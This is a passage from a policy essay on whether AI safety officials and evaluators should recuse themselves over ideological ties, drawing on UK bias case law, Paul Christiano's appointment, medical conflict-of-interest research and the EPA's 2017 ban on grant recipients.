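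No court decided whether Khan could judge the Within purchase. A federal judge refused to block it, Meta completed it in February 2023, and the FTC dropped its own case later that month. Amazon had also failed to get Khan removed from its cases by then, according to Fortune (2023). It therefore remains unsettled whether someone who has demanded that the government block everything a company does is disqualified from judging that company. The same question would arise if someone who had called on the government to stop every new OpenAI model later had to rule on one.

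### The fair-minded observer in UK law

British courts can overturn a decision for apparent bias, even if nobody thinks the decision-maker was actually biased. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out the modern test in *Porter v Magill* in 2001. The test is met if a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was "a real possibility" of bias.

The case concerned an auditor, whose job is closer to an AI evaluator's than a judge's is. John Magill was investigating Westminster City Council, whose leaders had sold council homes in marginal wards to people they expected to vote Conservative. He announced his findings at a press conference before he had finished investigating. The Lords thought this was unwise but found no real possibility of bias, because he had made clear that the findings were provisional and went on to consider the council leaders' arguments.

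A court can overturn a ruling over a judge's link to a cause without applying this test, as the Lords did in the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator. In November 1998 they had decided three to two that he was not immune from arrest and extradition. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against him. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was the unpaid chair of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and he had not told Pinochet's lawyers.

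Hoffmann had no money at stake, and the Lords did not find that he was actually biased. They still set aside the ruling in December 1998 and published their reasons in January 1999. Until then, automatic disqualification had mainly covered judges with a financial interest in a case. The Lords extended it to a judge who promotes "the same causes in the same organisation" as one of the parties. A new panel of seven reheard the case and ruled against Pinochet again, although on far fewer charges.

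The Pinochet rule is narrow. It applied to Hoffmann because he helped run an organisation closely tied to a party, but the Lords said judges could normally hear cases involving charities whose work they supported. In *Helow v Home Secretary* (2008), a Palestinian asylum seeker objected to a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had published fiercely anti-Palestinian articles. The Lords rejected the objection because membership alone did not show that the judge shared those views.

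Published opinions can disqualify a judge if they are strong and closely related to the subject of the case. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in *Timmins v Gormley*, a personal injury case, because the part-time judge had written articles that strongly favoured injured people over insurers, although he had no connection with either side. A judge who had published similarly strong views about AI developers might be disqualified from hearing a claim against one.

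### Why officials get more freedom than judges

Under British law, an official may lean toward one outcome as long as she is still willing to listen, which the courts call predisposition. If she has already closed her mind, the courts call it predetermination and can overturn her decision. The American test for rule-writers is similar.

In 1946 the planning minister, Lewis Silkin, told a hostile crowd in Stevenage that the government was going to build a new town there. He then held the required inquiry and approved the town. The House of Lords upheld his decision because the law only required him to consider the objections genuinely. In 2008 the Court of Appeal took a similar view of councillors in Redcar who approved a seafront development shortly before an election. Voters elect councillors to pursue policies, so evidence that they favoured a project does not prove that they had closed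 their minds. Parliament wrote a similar protection for councillors into the Localism Act 2011.

The automatic disqualification rule from Pinochet's case might not apply to policy officials. Ministers take office to pursue policies, and their civil servants are supposed to carry out those policies whatever they think of them. Judges have no such role, and they can usually hand a case to another judge. If supporting a cause disqualified people from policy work, someone who had campaigned for cleaner rivers could not become environment minister.

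The law gives officials less freedom when their work resembles a judge's. If a future UK regulator had to decide whether one developer could release a model, and a safety nonprofit formally opposed the release, an official on the nonprofit's board would be in much the same position as Hoffmann. AISI makes no such decisions today, and a court would find little to overturn in its test reports or CAISI's.

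Terms of appointment can be stricter than the courts' rules. The terms that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published for Matt Clifford required him to declare non-financial interests, including those of close family. He had to stay out of any matter in which he had a financial interest, but had to stay out over a non-financial interest only "where the interest might suggest a danger of bias".

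This wording resembles "a real danger" of bias, the older test that *Porter v Magill* replaced. It may be stricter than both the old test and the new one, because an interest only has to suggest a danger, not a real one. The terms do not define a non-financial interest. A board seat at a safety nonprofit would surely count, and so might a relative's job at one, like that of Clifford's family member at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A sincere belief that AI is dangerous, or that Britain needs much more of it, is harder to classify as an interest. Clifford's job was to promote AI's opportunities, so enthusiasm for AI could hardly have disqualified him.

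### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, before the Commerce Department prepared to hire him for the new US AI Safety Institute in 2024. That March, VentureBeat reported that staff at NIST were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people should give priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

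The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say how many staff objected. It also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Kaushik sympathised with scientists who were uneasy about testing for hypothetical dangers. They worried partly about method, since NIST was used to measuring things that already exist. An agency can address that concern by asking other scientists to review the tests. Commerce appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April.

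His beliefs did not require him to recuse himself under US law. Note 2 protects those beliefs if they are moral views, and effective altruism is not an organisation that could be a party to a test or contract. He could have sought advice about his reputation under the catch-all provision, but nobody could have made him follow it. The prejudgment cases would not have helped the objectors either, because he was going to run tests, not judge companies or issue rules.

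The impartiality rule did apply to some of his former roles. For a year after leaving the Alignment Research Center, he would have needed permission to work on a contract for which it was bidding. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he took the government job, so he had a covered relationship with the trust for a year. The trust is legally separate from Anthropic, but a reasonable person could well have questioned his impartiality in a test of Anthropic's models. The rule no longer covered his job at OpenAI, which he had left in 2021.

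His nonprofit had also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. If he had later judged a legal case about that model's safety, he might have been in Dixon's position with the drug companies, judging facts he had helped investigate.

If Christiano had joined AISI in Britain, he would have declared his nonprofit work and his seat on the trust, and his line manager would have decided how to handle them. The manager could have kept him away from Anthropic's models for longer than a year. They might also have discussed his links to effective altruism, since the civil service rules cover perceived conflicts and close working relationships. But a fair-minded observer would probably not see a real possibility of bias in a safety tester who thinks AI is dangerous. Under the Helow decision, belonging to a movement whose other members hold stronger views would not change that.

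Either government would also have run a legal risk by rejecting him for his beliefs. US agencies may not reject candidates for career jobs because of their religion or party, though effective altruism is probably neither. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also protects philosophical beliefs. In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a strong belief in man-made climate change and the duty to act on it could qualify. A belief in a moral duty to protect future generations from AI might qualify too. A department could still keep him off a particular test for a good reason, but refusing to hire him for being an effective altruist would be much harder to defend.

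The objection to Christiano has since become official rhetoric. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". That hostility creates no new duty to recuse, so a CAISI evaluator who agrees with the movement may test the same models as a colleague who agrees with the White House.

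## Whether ideological ties should require recusal

The law mostly does not require officials to recuse themselves because of their beliefs. It is hard to settle whether it should, partly because people use "ideological tie" to describe many things that are not beliefs. For example, an official who worries about AI may also have a job waiting at a safety nonprofit, and it is easier to decide whether the job should require recusal than whether the worry should.

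### Ties that are really about money or careers

Medicine has the same difficulty with what researchers call non-financial conflicts of interest. Grundy's *The nature and range of so-called “non-financial” interests* classes several of them as material, including employment, book sales and a doctor's income from a particular procedure. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum. A scientist who discovers that a receptor matters in cancer may believe strongly in its importance and also expect promotion, funding and patent income from the discovery.

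The table sorts the ties of officials who work on AI in a similar way.

| Tie | Kind | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| A right to return to a safety nonprofit | Financial | Count the nonprofit's finances as the official's own, as section 208 does |
| A pending grant application to a safety funder | Financial | Withdraw it, or recuse from matters involving the funder |
| Royalties from a book on AI's dangers or its promise | Financial | Disclose them, or give them up while in office |
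| Ten years at employers that depend on one funder | Career | Treat the funder like a former employer for a limited time |
| Close friends at a nonprofit | Personal | Stay out of decisions about their work |
| A famous forecast of disaster, or of safety | Reputation | Let someone else judge whether it came true |
| A signature on an open letter | Belief | Disputed |

The Commerce lawyer who signed the open letter is the purest case of an ideological tie, because his only tie is a belief. The AISI team leader who spent ten years at safety nonprofits has mostly career ties.

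### The case for stricter treatment

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, give a 2005 Scottish case as an example of what goes wrong when people worry about beliefs more than money. The judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a case about a lifelong smoker. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the experts on the other side had worked for nothing. He thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had dedicated their careers to their research.

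The judge's general worry was still reasonable. Someone who has argued for ten years that AI could kill everyone will not enjoy reporting that a frightening model is harmless, and the same is true of someone who has mocked that fear for ten years and must report that the model is dangerous. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite studies in which peer reviewers were biased against results that conflicted with their own views, and in which experts favoured their own specialty's treatments. They also describe William McBride, the doctor who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects, who later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did the same and falsified data to support the claim.

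The evidence on non-financial interests is much weaker than the evidence on money. It comes from a few observational studies of mixed quality, and researchers have rarely replicated them. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a surgeon may believe in an operation because it works. The research justifies some care with officials who hold strong beliefs, but not treating a belief like $4 million of stock.

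A second argument concerns networks. People who worry about AI risk often know each other, and an official may hire and seek advice from that circle. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge one model in five, and the majority decides. The majority misjudges about one model in ten if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in five if all three make the same mistakes because they learned the same assumptions from the same people. Hiring more people like them wouldn't lower that rate.

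Recusal is a poor remedy when three evaluators from the same circle think alike, because removing one leaves the other two. Hiring someone from outside that circle would help more. The same applies to an office full of former OpenAI engineers, who may share assumptions about which risks are real.

The third argument is that an official's future career may depend on one funder. An evaluator who hopes to return to safety research may fear that a reassuring report will lose her a grant from Coefficient Giving, even if nobody there has ever suggested this. That incentive is real, but the government can treat it as a career incentive rather than an ideological tie. For example, it could count any funder that supplies more than half of a former employer's budget as a former employer too.

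This would not remove her hope of a future grant, but nothing removes an evaluator's hope of a job at a frontier developer either, and the developer would pay her much more. If a government barred departing evaluators from taking safety grants but let them join the companies they had tested, it would be addressing only the smaller temptation.

### The case against

Anyone who knows enough about frontier models to test them has probably formed a view of how dangerous they are. An agency that excluded people with such views would be left with people who know little, or people whose views nobody notices because they match the agency head's. Bero and Grundy similarly argue that scientists who call themselves neutral gain influence even though they also have a stake in the result.

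This shows that having a view should not disqualify anyone, but some views can still interfere with an official's work. For example, an evaluator who has said that no test could reassure her is not much use as a tester.

Beliefs are also impossible to sell. Bero and Grundy build on this in the first of three tests for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

1. A person could, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict of interest. A researcher can sell shares but cannot shed her training.
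2. A conflict of interest pushes consistently in one direction, as a sponsor's money pushes towards results that favour the sponsor.
3. The influence of a conflict can spread far beyond one person, because a sponsor can pay many people at once.

The first test works better as a guide to remedies than as a definition. An official cannot stop being related to her brother, but few people would want her to judge his bid for a contract. Bero and Grundy accept that relationships can create conflicts, but reply that a person could in theory end the relationship or rearrange her duties. By that standard, a department could rearrange the lawyer's duties too.

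The second test is weak when the belief is public. Bero and Grundy are right that a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate, but anyone can guess which way the lawyer leans on a proposal to halt superhuman AI. His position on narrower questions is harder to infer from his letter. He might support a licensing scheme because it would slow developers down, or oppose it because it would give them official permission to carry on.

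The third test is the most useful for AI, and it suggests focusing on funders. The lawyer's opinion affects the documents he drafts, while a philanthropy or a group of AI companies that funds research groups, advocacy and fellowships can spread one view across many offices. A rule aimed at concentrated funding would cover both kinds of funder without requiring officials to disclose their beliefs.

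Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, see "no meaningful conceptual distinctions" and few practical differences between financial and non-financial conflicts, and want people to consider both carefully. They are right that either kind can distort judgment, but in government the practical differences are large. An ethics official can count an evaluator's shares, compare them with a limit and tell her to sell. The official cannot measure how strongly the lawyer believes something, and the lawyer could not comply with an order to believe it less.

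The government would also lose more expertise by requiring recusal over beliefs than over shares. Suppose CAISI has six people who can test whether a model helps to make biological weapons, and four of them have publicly called for limits on such models. If those four owned stock in developers, they could sell it and return to work within months, but if they had to recuse themselves over their opinions, CAISI would have only two testers for as long as the four held those opinions. A narrower rule would exclude fewer experts, but it would have to be based on something other than their opinions.

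Finally, the head of an agency could use a rule about beliefs to get rid of opponents. Almost every AI specialist has signed, posted or said something that a hostile boss could call a commitment. Collin Burns apparently lost the top job at CAISI over his time at Anthropic without any such rule, but removing people one at a time is slow and embarrassing. A rule would let an administration remove a whole group at once and describe this as ethics. Critics accused the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of something similar in 2017.

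### The EPA's ban on its own grant recipients

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone receiving an EPA grant from serving on the agency's 22 advisory committees, which cover matters such as air quality and pesticides. Pruitt said that $77 million in grants over three years raised a question about the scientists' independence (Thomas, 2017, *EPA Bars Grant Recipients from Serving on Science Advisory Panels*). According to a memorandum, the grants could also create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's objectivity.

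The concern had some basis, because a scientist who depends on an agency's money has a reason not to annoy it. But the EPA awarded the grants through competitive peer review, and the committees had no say in who got them. The EPA also already had a narrower rule that members step aside when their committee discussed their own research, and the public minutes recorded these recusals.

The ban exempted people whose grants went to state, tribal or local governments. It did not cover members who received money from industries the EPA regulates. Ten Senate Democrats called this a "striking" double standard. Pruitt also replaced the academics who chaired three of the main committees with a Texas state regulator, a consultant and a waste company executive.

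Members with grants had to choose between their grants and their seats. Peter Adams, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, kept his grant and lost his seat on a panel about air pollution. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard of the University of Washington gave up her role in a $3 million study of the health effects of air pollution to keep her seat, according to the First Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020).

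GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared the membership of two committees before and after the change:

| Committee | Academics in January 2017 | Academics in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The ban was only one of the causes. Months earlier, the EPA had stopped automatically renewing some members' terms, and five members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had reached the end of their permitted service. The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately reduced academics' share of the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too much for one group. That is a reasonable argument about balance, but the memorandum had defended the ban as a way to protect members' independence.

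Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In February, the Southern District of New York held the ban arbitrary in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020). The EPA could not point to any grant recipient who had given biased advice. It had not explained why the existing recusals were inadequate, or checked how the ban would affect the balance of views that the law requires on advisory committees. The First Circuit ruled in March that courts could review the ban. In April the New York court struck it down, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

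Six days later, the D.C. Circuit's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020) added a second objection. The EPA had ignored its own earlier conclusion, and OGE's, that grant recipients could serve ethically. It had also made a new ethics rule without OGE's agreement. The D.C. Circuit rejected the New York court's view that nobody could sue over OGE's procedure. In June the EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal and accepted that any blanket ban would need OGE's agreement.

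No court said that the government may never exclude such people, and the D.C. Circuit expressly left the EPA free to try again if it explained itself. If Commerce created an advisory committee on frontier models and barred everyone who had taken money from Coefficient Giving, it would have to explain why ordinary recusal was not enough, consider which experts it would lose and persuade OGE to agree. If it barred people for their moral views, OGE would also have to depart from its own note protecting them.

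The rulings offer much less protection to an individual like Burns, who had no policy to challenge, than to the scientists, who could challenge a written policy that covered thousands of people.

### The same rule for both sides

A simple way to check a proposed rule is to apply it to an official who holds the opposite view but is otherwise in the same position. If the lawyer must recuse himself from a testing rule because he signed a letter calling for a halt, a colleague who signed a letter calling for no regulation must recuse herself too. If people would let her take part because her view is "just policy", they are objecting to his opinion, not to a conflict of interest.

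The Food and Drug Administration seems to have treated critics and enthusiasts differently when recusing advisers for their views. *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?* (Lenzer, 2016) reports that the agency rejected advisers who had raised concerns about the safety of drugs and devices, but could not name one it had recused for enthusiasm. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of the agency's recusals for "intellectual conflicts of interest", in which every case ended with a decision that favoured industry. Some of those decisions may have been correct, but advisers who favour a product can have intellectual conflicts too.

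A neutrally worded rule can still exclude mostly one group. EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt's ban on grant recipients serving on the agency's advisory committees never mentioned anyone's views, but it fell mostly on scientists at universities and nonprofits, because they are the ones who receive EPA grants. In the First Circuit case over the ban, the scientists alleged that the number of industry-affiliated members on the Science Advisory Board had tripled. An agency should therefore estimate who would have to leave before it adopts a rule.

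A ban on members of movements with strong views about AI would be lopsided in the same way. Effective altruists are easy to find because their movement has organisations, conferences and public pledges, while people who believe that any regulation would let China take the lead are harder to find because they have no membership list. A fair rule has to refer to things that people on both sides do, such as running a campaign group, sitting on its board or promising a particular decision.

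Once an enthusiast for rapid development has sold her AI shares, recusal rules should treat her optimism the same way as the lawyer's fear. Some people in the safety movement might reply that the two sides are different because enthusiasts often own AI shares, but Section 208 already covers those shares.

Applying the same recusal rules to officials of every view does not require an agency to employ equal numbers from each side. AISI exists to study AI's risks, so it will attract people who worry about them, just as a department for economic growth will attract people who favor growth.

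### Four remedies for three officials

To balance the AISI team leader and the Commerce lawyer with an example from the other side, suppose a White House adviser spent six years running a group that campaigned for faster AI development with money from AI investors. She has sold all her own shares. The table applies four possible remedies to all three officials, regardless of what current law requires of them.

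| Remedy | AISI team leader | Commerce lawyer | White House adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of affiliations | Names her old employers and their main funder | Has no affiliation to name | Names the group and its donors |
| A balanced panel | Sets testing standards with someone who doubts the risks | Drafts the rule with someone who opposes a halt | Gives advice alongside someone who wants limits |
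| Recusal from matters involving an organisation the official served | Stays out of her old employers' bids | No effect | Stays out of any contract or grant for the group |
| Full recusal from AI policy and testing | Loses her job in all but name | Loses all his AI work | Loses most of her job |

**Disclosure of affiliations** takes little effort, but people seldom volunteer the information. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues cite a study of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed non-financial ones. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, has used a broad definition of non-financial interests. *Managing Conflicts of Interest in the UK National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) Clinical Guidelines Programme* quotes the definition, which covers holding office in an advocacy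 group with a direct interest in the topic, public statements that could reasonably seem to prejudice someone's reading of the evidence, and clear opinions reached through research. The lawyer would have to declare his letter under that definition, but so would nearly every expert who had ever published a conclusion. Declarations this broad are useful only if they do not lead automatically to exclusion.

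Governments should not ask officials whether they are effective altruists, for the same reason they should not ask about religion. A debate about male circumcision in a Danish medical journal produced the better idea that authors could state their position on the practice without revealing their faith. An official who works on AI could likewise list her public positions on testing or licensing. Disclosure should not be the only remedy, because experiments suggest that it can make advisers feel freer to exaggerate.

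Balanced panels deal best with shared assumptions. In Bero and Grundy's model for a panel that awards research grants, candidates write a statement about their background and how it might affect their decisions. The organisers then change the membership if some views are over-represented. Financial conflicts are handled separately. The chair has none, fewer than half the members have any, and those who do stay out of the applications concerned.

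For a model test, the team leader and a sceptical colleague could agree beforehand which results would count as dangerous. This would prevent her from raising the alarm over a result she had agreed was safe, or him from dismissing one he had agreed was dangerous. Finding the extra staff for this is harder for CAISI than for AISI. An office can also take balance too far by recruiting someone who knows little about the subject just because he disagrees with everyone else. The lawyer only needs a reviewer with different views to read his drafts.

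A good model for **recusal from matters involving an organisation the official served** is the policy of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. A review author who helped write a study may not decide whether to include it, extract its data or judge its quality, but may work on the rest of the review. If the team leader designed a safety test at her old nonprofit, someone else should decide whether AISI adopts it, but she could still run AISI's other tests.

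This would take away little of her work. If her old employers were involved in two of her team's 20 projects, she would lose a tenth of it. Two years would be a reasonable limit, as in Biden's ethics pledge, and the same limit should apply to the White House adviser's campaign group. Both officials could still help write a rule for all frontier developers, where their beliefs matter most. But colleagues with other views can challenge a draft rule, and the public can often comment on it before it takes effect.

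Full recusal suits a medical journal, which can easily find another peer reviewer, and most journals and funders require it of reviewers with any conflict. AISI would struggle to find another team leader with ten years' experience, and a replacement would probably hold opinions of their own. The evidence that beliefs distort judgment is too thin to justify losing such a leader, and the risk of a purge is too great.

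The first three remedies together would address most of the reasonable arguments for stricter treatment. Complete recusal from a single decision still makes sense if an official has promised its outcome, whether the promise was to block every OpenAI model or to approve every American one.
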